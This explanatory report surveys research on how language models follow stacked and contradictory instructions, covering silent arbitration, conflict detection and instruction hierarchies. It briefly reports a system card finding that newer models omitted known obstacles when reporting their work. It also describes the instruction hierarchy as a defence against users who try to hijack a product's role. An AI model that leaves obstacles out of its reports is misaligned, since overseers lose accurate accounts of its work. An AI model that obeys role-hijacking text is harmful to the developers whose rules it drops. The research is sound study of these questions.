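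Vasileva deliberately made 444 prompts impossible to satisfy, for example by forbidding the letter "e" and requiring the word "telephone". Models tended to break the same instruction in each type of contradiction. They included required words 73 to 100% of the time but obeyed the ban on a letter only 0 to 7% of the time. When one instruction banned digits and another required numbers, they nearly always followed the ban. Adding two to six compatible instructions hardly changed which of the contradictory ones they followed. Each type of contradiction appeared in only three versions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that when two teams' rules conflict, a model may break the same team's rule almost every time.

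### Twenty instructions that nobody checked for conflicts

Vasileva and Harada and colleagues kept contradictions out of their main tests. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) allowed them, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts for contradictions either. They gave three models a request for advice along with up to twenty instructions, drawn at random from a set of 22 covering format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content. A program checked whether the models followed each instruction.

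| Model | Follow rate, 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

The three models perform almost equally well with five instructions, but their results differ widely with twenty. Their ranking also depends on the task. When given twenty instructions for writing code, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of them, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the fewest.

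One answer by GPT-5-mini to a prompt with eight instructions shows how a single choice can cause several failures. The model followed the instruction to reply in JSON, a data format in which the whole reply consists of labelled fields inside braces. This left no place for the required closing "Summary:" line or the section headed "Assumptions". All 29 words of the JSON were on one line, which broke the ten-word limit for the first line. The reply also broke a rule to use only lower-case letters. None of these four failures produced an error.

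Anand and Chattaraj then tested all 231 pairs of instructions. For each pair, they compared how often a model followed both instructions to the product of its rates for each one alone. Fifteen pairs are logically impossible to follow, and nine of those involve the JSON instruction. The others include "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words", and lower-case text with an answer that begins "Answer:".

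These fifteen pairs make part of the decline unavoidable. A stack of twenty leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so it always contains contradictions. Going by the list of impossible pairs, even a perfect model would have to break at least four of the twenty instructions in most stacks, and at least two in any stack. The highest possible follow rate is then usually 80%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 60% is much closer to the best possible result than the drop from 96% suggests. The follow rate also depends on which instructions a model prioritizes. A model that obeys the JSON instruction in a stack of twenty can satisfy at most twelve instructions in total, while one that ignores it can satisfy more.

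In other pairs, the instructions are compatible but the model still doesn't follow both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points when asked, and always included an assumptions section with at least two items when asked. Given both instructions, it never satisfied both. An answer could satisfy both by putting two of the five bullets in the assumptions section, but the instructions read as if each was written for a separate part of the answer, like modules by two authors.

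Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs conflict in this way, but their 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not contain that estimate. The 12% matches a direct count for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26 of 216 pairs), while the interval presumably comes from a resampling procedure that tends to find fewer conflicts. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that the number depends on the rule for statistical significance, and put more weight on which pairs conflict. The evidence that the same pairs conflict in different models is modest, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28 between models.

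### Interference between pairs or plain accumulation

Anand and Chattaraj conclude that conflicts between pairs of instructions drive the decline. Vasileva concludes that the decline can happen without instructions interfering with each other, because many small chances of failure combine into a large one. A team can find and rewrite the conflicting pairs if a few of them cause most of the failures. But if each instruction adds about the same chance of failure, rearranging the prompt won't help, and the team has to remove instructions or find a model that follows each one more reliably.

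Vasileva's main evidence is the weak correlation between failures. If two instructions compete, a model that satisfies one should tend to break the other, which would produce a negative correlation. Only one of 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05. (Vasileva describes a negative correlation as a sign that two instructions are easier together, which is backwards, since it makes satisfying both less likely than independence would.)

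But this test can't detect one instruction that consistently suppresses another. Suppose a model always follows the JSON instruction and, as a result, always breaks the limit on the first line. The interference is total, but neither result varies, so there is no correlation to measure. Anand and Chattaraj's comparison with each instruction's success rate when that instruction is given alone would show the interference.

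In Vasileva's own formula, the follow rate also falls, from 72% to 29% at twelve instructions. If the instructions had no effect on one another, it would stay at 72% and only joint success would fall. So the other instructions somehow make each one harder to follow, which is interference even if no particular pair is responsible. The cause might be a general strain on the model, a shortage of space in the answer, or the task itself becoming harder as more requirements apply to the same text.

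The evidence that pairwise conflicts explain the decline also has gaps. Anand and Chattaraj found the fewest conflicting pairs in GPT-5-mini, the model that declined most, and they attribute its decline to accumulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 41 pairs together less often than predicted, including those that were impossible to satisfy, and 42 pairs more often. For instance, it was often better at naming sources when another instruction gave them a natural place. Anand and Chattaraj didn't test whether their pairwise results could predict what happens in a prompt with twenty instructions.

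An experiment could settle whether the number of instructions or their particular combination matters by using only compatible instructions and keeping their number fixed. Experimenters would measure how often a model follows one target instruction as they replace the others. Particular combinations matter if the success rate depends on which other instructions are present, and only the number matters if the rate stays the same after every replacement. The experimenters could then check whether knowing which pairs interfere in short prompts predicts failures in long ones better than counting the instructions does.

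Harada and colleagues came closest to that last step. For their writing tasks, a formula that used only the number of instructions predicted joint success at ten instructions with an average error of 2 points, and adding which instructions were present didn't improve the prediction. For code with six rules, adding this information reduced the error from 5 points to 3. They didn't include pairs of instructions in the formula. Their results suggest that the number of instructions is often enough for a rough forecast, but the 79-character rule shows that a forecast based on averages can be far off for a particular rule.

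### How many instructions are too many

Practitioners often look for a maximum number of instructions, and much of the discussion goes back to *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. With 500 words required, the best model included 68% of them. As the list grew, reasoning models such as o3 stayed almost perfect up to a point and then deteriorated quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. Models were most likely to favour the beginning of the list over the end when it contained 150 to 200 words.

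These limits rose within a year. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Newer models scored 100% with 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750.

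Arize concludes that developers can now write very long instruction files and expect models to follow them. Its result supports this for requirements that work like a list of words, but the same model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% joint success with seven of Vasileva's instructions. A model can add a required word to a report with one extra sentence, which has little effect on the other required words. But an exact word count or a ban on a letter applies to the whole text, so any sentence added for another purpose can break it. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words also still omits 50, which may be harmless in a business report but not in a list of legal requirements.

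Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that none of these tests cleanly measures a model's limit, because all the instructions apply to one text. Adding an instruction therefore narrows the range of acceptable answers as well as giving the model more to keep track of. Kutomanov instead uses a text of random nouns with rules such as "lake -> stone", which tells the model to replace every "lake" with "stone". Each rule affects only its own word, and a program can compute the correct result at every position.

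GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could apply about 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of replacements correct, or 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. These figures are far more precise than "about 200 instructions", but they measure a narrower skill. If errors were independent, only about 15% of answers with 37 replacements would be free of mistakes at 95% accuracy (0.95³⁷).

Instructions also accumulate over a conversation. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which users added requirements while asking about images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 100% of the requirements when there was one, but 74% when there were six. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share followed by an average of 22 percentage points across three models, so part of the problem was finding instructions scattered through the conversation.

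Results vary widely on tests built from more realistic prompts. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected prompts from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. According to Kutomanov's summary, even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these prompts completely. A model that followed each requirement about 90% of the time, independently, would get the same result on prompts with twelve requirements. Kutomanov also cites a test of 1,645 expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each, in which GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in 78% of cases. A judge model graded those answers, so the true figure may be lower.

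OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the latest of these tests, and the jump from 500 words to 5,000 shows how quickly a published limit can go out of date. The product rule still applies, though. A model that follows each instruction 99% of the time would follow all twelve in an average *AGENTIF* prompt about 89% of the time, and the 11% of answers that miss at least one instruction would look much like the rest.

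## Why models rarely report that instructions conflict

If one line of a C program declares `price` as a whole number and the next declares it as text, the compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, prints an error and produces no program. The programmer therefore finds out about the conflict before any customer does. A language model has no equivalent check, because it can always produce a next word, whatever the prompt contains. It can report a contradiction only by writing a sentence about it, and that sentence competes with every ordinary way of starting an answer.

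In a product, a sentence reporting the conflict would also reach the wrong person. The travel assistant's answers go to the traveller, who didn't write the first-name rule or the personal-data rule, probably can't see them, and can't change them. The brand and safety teams could change the rules, but they are not in the conversation.

### Contradictions, occasional conflicts and trade-offs

The first-name rule and the personal-data rule form a *logical contradiction*, meaning they conflict whatever the traveller asks. Anyone can find the conflict by reading the two rules together, without running the model.

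An *input-dependent conflict* arises only for some questions. An assistant can follow the length limit, the three-options rule and the refund-terms rule together until a traveller asks for flights whose terms run to a page. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives a more serious example, a sample prompt for an assistant that schedules appointments at a clinic. The assistant must always look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but it must also direct patients to call 911 immediately in urgent cases. It can follow both rules for a routine appointment but not in an emergency, and OpenAI notes that the prompt may look consistent at first glance. OpenAI fixes the conflict by adding a sentence that cancels the lookup in emergencies.

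An instruction can also conflict with a later message. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the morning's unread emails without senders' names, and changes their mind later in the conversation. The model has to work out whether the old instruction still applies.

In a *trade-off of degree*, compliance never becomes impossible. For example, under the warm-tone and travel-warning rules, an answer can mention a risk of kidnapping cheerfully, gravely or somewhere in between, but a warmer answer may sound less serious. A program that can only answer "conflict" or "no conflict" therefore has no definite point at which to report a conflict.

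What a warning could achieve depends on the type of conflict. A team can check for logical contradictions once, before release. Input-dependent conflicts may appear only when a user asks a question that triggers them. For a trade-off, the useful information is which instruction the answer favored.

### Models find most contradictions when asked

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested logical contradictions within a single request. The researchers wrote 100 simple requests, for things like emails, stories and travel plans, and had GPT-4o add requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. The expanded requests averaged 139 words. GPT-4o then wrote new requirements that contradicted existing ones. For instance, an itinerary must include national parks but must not mention them.

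Two people corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They rewrote doubtful cases, such as "150–200 words" paired with "brief", because "brief" has no definite limit. That left 864 contradictions. The experimenters built each conflicting prompt by adding one or more of the new requirements to the end of a prompt that had no conflicts. The test therefore covers the clearest kind of conflict and leaves out conflicts that are a matter of degree.

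When He and colleagues asked models whether a prompt contained a conflict, the best ones did well. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that answered "yes" to every prompt would average about 66%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, only about one point above that baseline.

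Every part of the test used the same 100 clean prompts, so the errors behind the scores can be calculated. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores imply that it found about 99% of the contradictions but also falsely reported contradictions in 26 of the clean prompts. DeepSeek-R1's scores imply that it found about 92% and raised 8 false alarms, and GPT-4o's that it found about 85% and raised 13. Claude's lower F1 therefore comes almost entirely from false alarms.

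Most models were worse at detecting conflicts between different kinds of requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two length limits, and 74.6% when they were of different kinds. One mixed pair requires the opening "Embark on an unforgettable journey" and bans the word "unforgettable". Two teams could easily produce a conflict like this if marketing supplies the slogan and somebody else maintains a list of banned words. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet had almost no gap (87.7% against 86.3%).

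### Models usually answer without mentioning the conflict

He and colleagues then gave models the conflicting requests as ordinary tasks, without asking about conflicts. One task was to write a software developer an email of exactly five sentences that also had at least ten. The email also had to begin with both "I hope this message finds you well" and an apology. GPT-4o wrote an email that began with the greeting, without pointing out either contradiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed both contradictions and asked which version the user wanted.

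GPT-4o's reply was much more typical. With one or two conflicts in the request, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models in this test, alerted the user in 45%. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it chose a resolution, told the user and completed the task. The Claude models acknowledged the problem more often when requests contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six.

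Poor detection doesn't fully explain why models rarely report conflicts. Qwen2.5-32B detected conflicts almost perfectly when a request contained more than two of them, but it rarely mentioned them when it had a task to do. GPT-4o sorted the 3,600 answers in this part of the study and agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 400, so grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with instructions that are more like a tone guide or a company policy than a sentence count. The prompts gave a model two opposing *personas*, descriptions of a character whose priorities it should adopt, and gave neither precedence. In one of the eight pairs, the first persona is an analyst who keeps every number and qualification, even if the result is hard to follow. The second puts everything in plain words and leaves out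 the figures, even if the result is incomplete. Other pairs included a buyer and a seller, and a risk-taker and a risk-avoider.

The experimenters tested five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 20 tasks per pair. They chose half the tasks to favour one side and half to favour the other, so that the choice of tasks wouldn't bias the result.

| How far the answer acknowledged the conflict | Asked whether the personas are compatible | Given an ordinary task |
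| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated that both could not be fully satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned a tension or trade-off | 63% | 43% |
| Did not mention it | 4% | 50% |

Lee and colleagues call this pattern silent arbitration. The 96% in the middle column is weaker evidence than it appears. The question suggests that there may be a problem, and all eight pairs did conflict, so a model that reported tension between any two personas would score just as well. *ConInstruct* is better evidence that models can tell conflicting prompts from clean ones, because it included both. Neither study shows that a model detects the conflict while it writes. A model asked directly about compatibility has to address it, but a model asked whether to bet a day's income on the horses does not.

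### Which side wins, and how visible the choice is

When models had to satisfy two personas at once, 45% of answers followed one and dropped the other. Another 30% blended the two, and 23% presented them separately, with phrases like "on the one hand" and "on the other". Only 2% declined to answer or asked which persona to follow.

Across all the pairs, the two sides won almost equally often, but some pairs showed strong preferences. One-sided answers favoured the buyer over the seller by 34 percentage points, and the quantitative analyst almost never won outright. In Vasileva's impossible prompts, which used simpler rules, models similarly broke the same side of a given contradiction nearly every time. The content of the instructions decided much of the outcome in both studies, so one team's rule could lose consistently even if the team had never ranked it below another's.

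The judge model scored each answer from −2 (entirely the first persona) to +2 (entirely the second), and 35% of the apparent compromises were off the midpoint, closer to one persona than the other. When the personas were the analyst and the plain-speaking explainer, 45% of compromises leaned towards plain language and 2% towards the analyst.

A second judge model put the overall share of leaning compromises at 54%, so the exact figure depends on the grader. For this pair, Lee and colleagues also counted digits, which required no judge. With only the analyst persona, models wrote 12 to 19 digits per 100 words, and many answers under both personas contained far fewer. If the travel company's legal team wants every fare condition and its product team wants plain, short answers, a reply that seems to serve both may still omit most of the conditions.

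The way the prompt joined the personas had a large effect on the answers. Lee and colleagues compared three versions: "You are both a … and a …", a version that described each persona under its own label, and one that ran the two descriptions together. On average, 28% of answers would have had to change category (one-sided, blended, separate or refused) to make one version's results match another's. For paraphrases of the first version, the figure was 3%. Separate labels led to more answers that kept the two sides apart. Running the descriptions together led to more one-sided answers, which is a concern for teams that paste their sections one after another, because the result is close to the third version.

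### Whether the later instruction wins

Models resolve conflicts silently, and the two studies seem to disagree about whether developers can control the outcome by changing the order of the instructions. For conflicts about content, keywords and phrases, He and colleagues moved the new, contradictory requirement from after the original one to before it. Models were more likely to follow each requirement when it came later. In the persona study, order made little difference overall. Of the answers that leaned towards one persona, 52.5% leaned towards the one described first.

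Part of the explanation is that order had opposite effects in different pairs, and these largely cancelled out in the average over eight pairs. With the buyer and seller, coming first helped. On the scale from −2 to +2, answers leaned towards the buyer by 0.99 when the buyer came first and by only 0.17 when the seller did. With the political personas, coming second helped. Answers leaned towards the progressive by 0.34 when the conservative came first, and hardly leaned at all when the order was reversed.

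The layouts also differ in what they imply. A sentence at the end of a finished request, such as "The email must contain at least 10 sentences", reads like a correction. People usually expect a correction to replace what came before, and a model trained on human writing may well have learned the same convention. "You are both a buyer and a seller" presents the two roles as equals and doesn't suggest that the second replaces the first. This version of the persona prompt had the largest order effect, and it slightly favoured the persona named first.

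Neither study tried the other's layout, and they used mostly different models, so this explanation remains untested. The results do show that the last instruction doesn't always win. Putting the refund-terms rule at the bottom of the travel assistant's prompt might help it override a contradictory rule higher up, but the legal team would have to test that pair. Developers can also ask models to rank instructions by who wrote them, but that is a separate mechanism with its own problems.

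### Telling the model to raise the alarm

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to report conflicts. He and colleagues tested this on four models by starting the prompt with an instruction to check whether any requirements were incompatible, carry out the request if none were, and otherwise stop and ask for clarification. Some requests contained one contradiction and others contained none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the instruction | Asked about a real conflict, with it | Asked needlessly about a clean request, with it | Share of questions that are justified if 5% of requests conflict |
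| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% | 17% |

The instruction worked, in the sense that GPT-4o went from asking almost never to asking almost always. It also made GPT-4o question two in five requests that had nothing wrong with them. The last column is not from the paper. It shows how much this matters when conflicts are uncommon. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 5% of them, or 50, contain a conflict. GPT-4o asks about 96% of those, which is 48 questions. It also asks about 40% of the 950 clean requests, which is 380. Of the 428 questions, only 48 concern a real conflict:

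48 / (48 + 380) ≈ 11%

In general, if a share *b* of requests conflict, the model flags a share *h* of those, and it flags a share *f* of the clean ones, then

share of flags that are real = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, *f* matters far more than *h*. Catching the last 4% of conflicts would raise the share of GPT-4o's questions that are justified only from about 11% to about 12%. For half of its questions to be justified, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 5%. The problem looks milder on the paper's test set, where 71% of GPT-4o's questions would be justified because clean and conflicting requests are equally common.

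The 5% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the kind of conflict. If two standing rules in a system prompt contradict each other, the conflict is present in every conversation, and a model that reliably reported it would interrupt every traveller to do so. A low rate is more realistic for conflicts that arise only with certain questions, and the calculation applies directly to those.

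Separating the check from the task seems to help. When GPT-4o only had to say whether a request contained a conflict, its scores imply 13 false alarms per 100 clean requests, against 40 when it had to check and then either write or ask. It found fewer of the conflicts, but if 5% of requests contained one, about a quarter of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-R1's implied error rates would raise that to 38%. The separate check also required the model to explain its reasoning before answering yes or no, which may account for some of the improvement. A developer could run such a check in the background and send the result to the team that maintains the prompt, so that a false alarm would take a few minutes to read and wouldn't delay a customer.

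Instead of staying silent or stopping to ask, a model can answer and add a line about the choice it made. A false alarm would then add only one unnecessary sentence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did this without being told to in 9% of cases with one or two conflicts. He et al. consider asking better because it leaves the decision with the user. Their added instruction told models only to ask, so they have no results for telling models to answer and note their choice.

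### Why models stay silent

The most likely explanation is training. People who compare answers for preference tuning may well find a finished email more helpful than a question about how many sentences it should have, especially if they haven't noticed the contradiction. Automatic scoring can also favor the finished email. An email with exactly five sentences passes one of two contradictory length checks, while a request for clarification passes neither and probably fails the checks on greeting and keywords too. This explanation fits the large differences between companies' models, since companies train differently. But neither *ConInstruct* nor *Silent Arbitration* varied the training, so the explanation remains an inference.

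Developers also tell models not to ask questions. To make GPT-5 work more independently, OpenAI's guide offers a sample instruction that includes "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". It tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the assumption for the user afterwards. Someone who adds these lines to a shared prompt to stop the agent from interrupting people may also remove the only warning that two other teams' sections contradict each other. If they leave out the part about documenting assumptions, the user won't get a record of them in place of that warning.

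Programmers, at least, want models to ask fewer questions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, tested GPT-5 before release. According to OpenAI, Cursor found that the model sometimes asked the user for clarification or next steps before acting, which caused unnecessary friction in longer tasks. Cursor's revised prompt told the model to attempt its plan and let the user accept or reject the result. This is weak evidence that most people would prefer an attempt to a question, because it comes from one company whose users can reject a change with a click. It also doesn't show whether people would mind a short note alongside the attempt.

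A model is often right not to mention a trivial conflict. If three flights with their refund terms take 104 words, few travellers would want to hear about the 100-word limit. A reasonable test is that the model should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of guessing wrong, *L* is the harm a wrong guess would do, and *c* is the burden of the interruption. OpenAI's guide applies the same reasoning to tools. It recommends that an agent ask sooner before making a payment than before running a search, and before deleting a file than before looking through one.

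OpenAI also describes its newer GPT-6 Astra in these terms. It says the model fills in routine gaps from context but asks the user when the answer might affect the result. In Codex, the model can continue with other parts of the task in the meantime, which lowers *c*. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This description concerns missing information, though. A contradiction is harder in one respect, because the model has to estimate *L* for a rule whose purpose it may not be able to see. The wording of the personal-data rule, "Never include personal data, names included", fits both a house style and a legal obligation.

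### What vendors advise, and what newer models disclose

OpenAI's published advice leaves developers to find contradictions in their prompts. Its GPT-5 guide says that contradictory or vague prompts can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens (text it writes for itself before answering) to try to reconcile the instructions instead of picking one at random. OpenAI gives no measurements of this. If OpenAI is right, the model at least sometimes processes the contradiction while reasoning but doesn't mention it in the answer. A developer might notice higher cost or a longer delay, but a difficult question also causes these.

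OpenAI's later guidance for GPT-5.1 similarly tells developers who see unwanted behaviour to check for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that shorter prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than many instructions about process, which would also leave fewer rules to conflict. *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, tells programmers to check AGENTS.md and similar files for consistency. This advice is sensible for a single author with a single file, but it is harder to follow when the rules come from four teams, a tool supplier and documents the software retrieves, because no one person reads the assembled prompt before it reaches the model.

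Newer models don't necessarily disclose more. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its safety report on them, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

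An obstacle isn't always a contradiction between instructions, and the finding doesn't show how often these models would mention a contradiction. But the user is in much the same position, because the model's account of its work leaves out something that stood in the way of the task.

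## What ranking instructions by source settles and what it leaves open

A traveller who writes "just the price, skip the refund terms" contradicts the legal team's refund-terms rule. This conflict has a settled answer because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to give instructions from some sources more weight than those from others. This trained ranking is called an *instruction hierarchy*. The developer ranks above the user, so the refund terms stay in, but the model should still keep the rest of the answer as brief as the traveller wanted.

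### How a model learns the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), mainly as a defence against people who try to hijack a product. They ranked the developer's system message highest, the user's messages below it, and the results of tools such as web searches lowest.

Rank matters only when instructions clash. If the system message sets up a chatbot for a car salesman and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should comply, since Spanish doesn't interfere with selling cars. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, the model should ignore that and carry on, or refuse if it can't.

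Wallace and colleagues created training examples with compatible instructions and with clashing ones. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, had a model split it into pieces, and placed the pieces at different ranks. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For clashing instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the ranking much better from these examples than from a system message that described it, although most of the tests measured resistance to attacks.

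The compatible examples are meant to stop the model from learning to ignore users altogether. This largely worked, but the trained model did worse on two sets of harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones.

It isn't always clear when two instructions clash. Wallace and colleagues count requests that are merely off-topic, such as asking the car salesman's chatbot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics. Asking the travel assistant for a packing list might also count, depending on how broadly the model interprets its job.

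### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 2025 has these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What belongs to it |
| --- | --- |
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override |
| System | Other rules from OpenAI, some of them in messages it adds to the prompt |
| Developer | The developer's messages, including what most companies call their system prompt |
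| User | The user's messages |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override, such as not swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

OpenAI also places some of its defaults at the developer and user levels. Each instruction takes the level of the message that contains it. The model should disregard an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it seems to be a mistake. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI adds that its released models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

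The ranking can change. Until September 2025, the top two levels had equal authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions list no further change to the order. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another revision on 29 October 2026.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, call the developer an "operator" and want Claude to treat operators like a fairly trusted employer and users like a fairly trusted member of the public. For example, if an airline's system prompt forbids discussing current weather, Claude should comply, as a new employee would, assuming the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. If a customer asks about the weather, Claude should say it can't discuss it. But the ordering "is not a strict hierarchy". Users are entitled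 to some things that an operator can't take away, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of Claude's trust.

They also distinguish between loosening a rule and tightening one. Suppose the system prompt allows swearing, but a note in the user's message, supposedly from the operator, forbids it. Claude can follow the note without knowing who wrote it, because it would accept the same request from a user. It should be much warier of a note that loosens a rule.

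### How often the higher-ranked instruction wins

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested ranking instructions by source on ordinary formatting rules. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as at least 10 sentences against fewer than 5, or English against French. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. They also tested each pair with the rules swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts, and used six models from 2024.

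The first column of results below shows how often models followed a rule given alone. The other columns show how often they followed only the higher-priority rule when rules conflicted.

| Model | One rule alone | Rule in system message | Same, with "You must always follow this constraint" | Rules labelled, with their order stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% | 71% |
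| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 43% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 10% | 12% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% | 37% |

Each pair of rules was tested with the ranks both ways round, so a model that ignored rank and always obeyed one of the two rules would score 50%. Without labels, only GPT-4o scored higher, and only with the firmer wording. The scores don't show how often models followed the user's rule, because an answer that broke both rules, such as a French reply with an English translation, also counted as a failure.

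The content of the rules also mattered. When two conflicting rules were both in the user's message, with neither ranked above the other, all six models favoured lower case over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving keywords out over including them. Geng and colleagues found that such preferences often overrode the ranking.

Some of these failures may come from reasonable readings of the prompt. "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" could easily be a default that the developer would let a user change. The firmer wording rules out that reading and raised every model's score, but five of the six still scored below 50%.

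Labeling the rules helped much more. The prompt called them "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated which to follow if they conflicted. Four of the models then followed the right one 71 to 77% of the time. Every model did better, some slightly and some considerably, when the priority was stated in the user's message instead of the system message. The larger models could therefore apply a stated priority between two named rules fairly well, but they were much worse at inferring priority from which message a rule was in. A travel company could name pairs of its own rules in the same way, but only after someone noticed that the two rules conflict.

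### Where newer models go wrong

Researchers can read a newer model's written reasoning to look for where ranking fails. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the process into three steps: the model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails, and write an answer that carries out that decision.

One study tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts between a formatting rule in the system message and a later request from the user. Zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges separated the two. When an answer broke the higher-ranked rule, a judge model read the reasoning and recorded the first step that went wrong. These diagnoses are approximate, because written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer.

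Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew. With no exchanges between the two instructions, Qwen mostly identified both and chose the wrong one. As conversations got longer, its reasoning more often left out or misstated the system message's rule. Models also sometimes reached the right decision in their reasoning but didn't follow it in their answer.

In a separate demonstration, Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma in the system message to respond only in English, then, in a later user message, asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma kept responding in English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. But when they asked it only whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, even in the long conversations.

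Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two checks that require no further training. In the first, the model looks for a conflict in the prompt while it writes its answer. If it finds one, the software discards the answer and starts again with a warning. In the second, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary.

The second check reduced formatting failures by 81 to 99% on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. If a model had been breaking the higher-ranked rule in 30% of answers, an 81% reduction would bring that below 6%. But on requests with no conflict, Gemma's median response time rose from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with the first check and 69.4 with the second.

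False alarms were also fairly rare. The first check needlessly flagged 0.2% of compatible requests on Gemma, 2.4% on GPT-5.3 and 12.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. He and colleagues found much higher rates when older models had to check and do the task in one go. The comparison is loose because Kariyappa and Suh excluded alarms that a judge considered defensible.

A fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy, placed after the user's message, also cut failures sharply and needed no extra call to the model. But the experimenters added it to prompts they knew contained a conflict, while a developer would have to add it to every message.

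### Rules that share a rank

None of this helps with the brand team's first-name rule and the safety team's personal-data rule. Kariyappa and Suh define the instructions a model should follow, which they call active, in a way that makes the reason plain:

active instructions = all instructions − { *i* : some instruction *j* conflicts with *i*, and rank(*j*) > rank(*i*) }

Both rules are in the system prompt, so they have the same rank and neither removes the other. The model is left with active instructions that no answer can satisfy together. The two checks have the same limit, because they look for violations of higher-ranked instructions.

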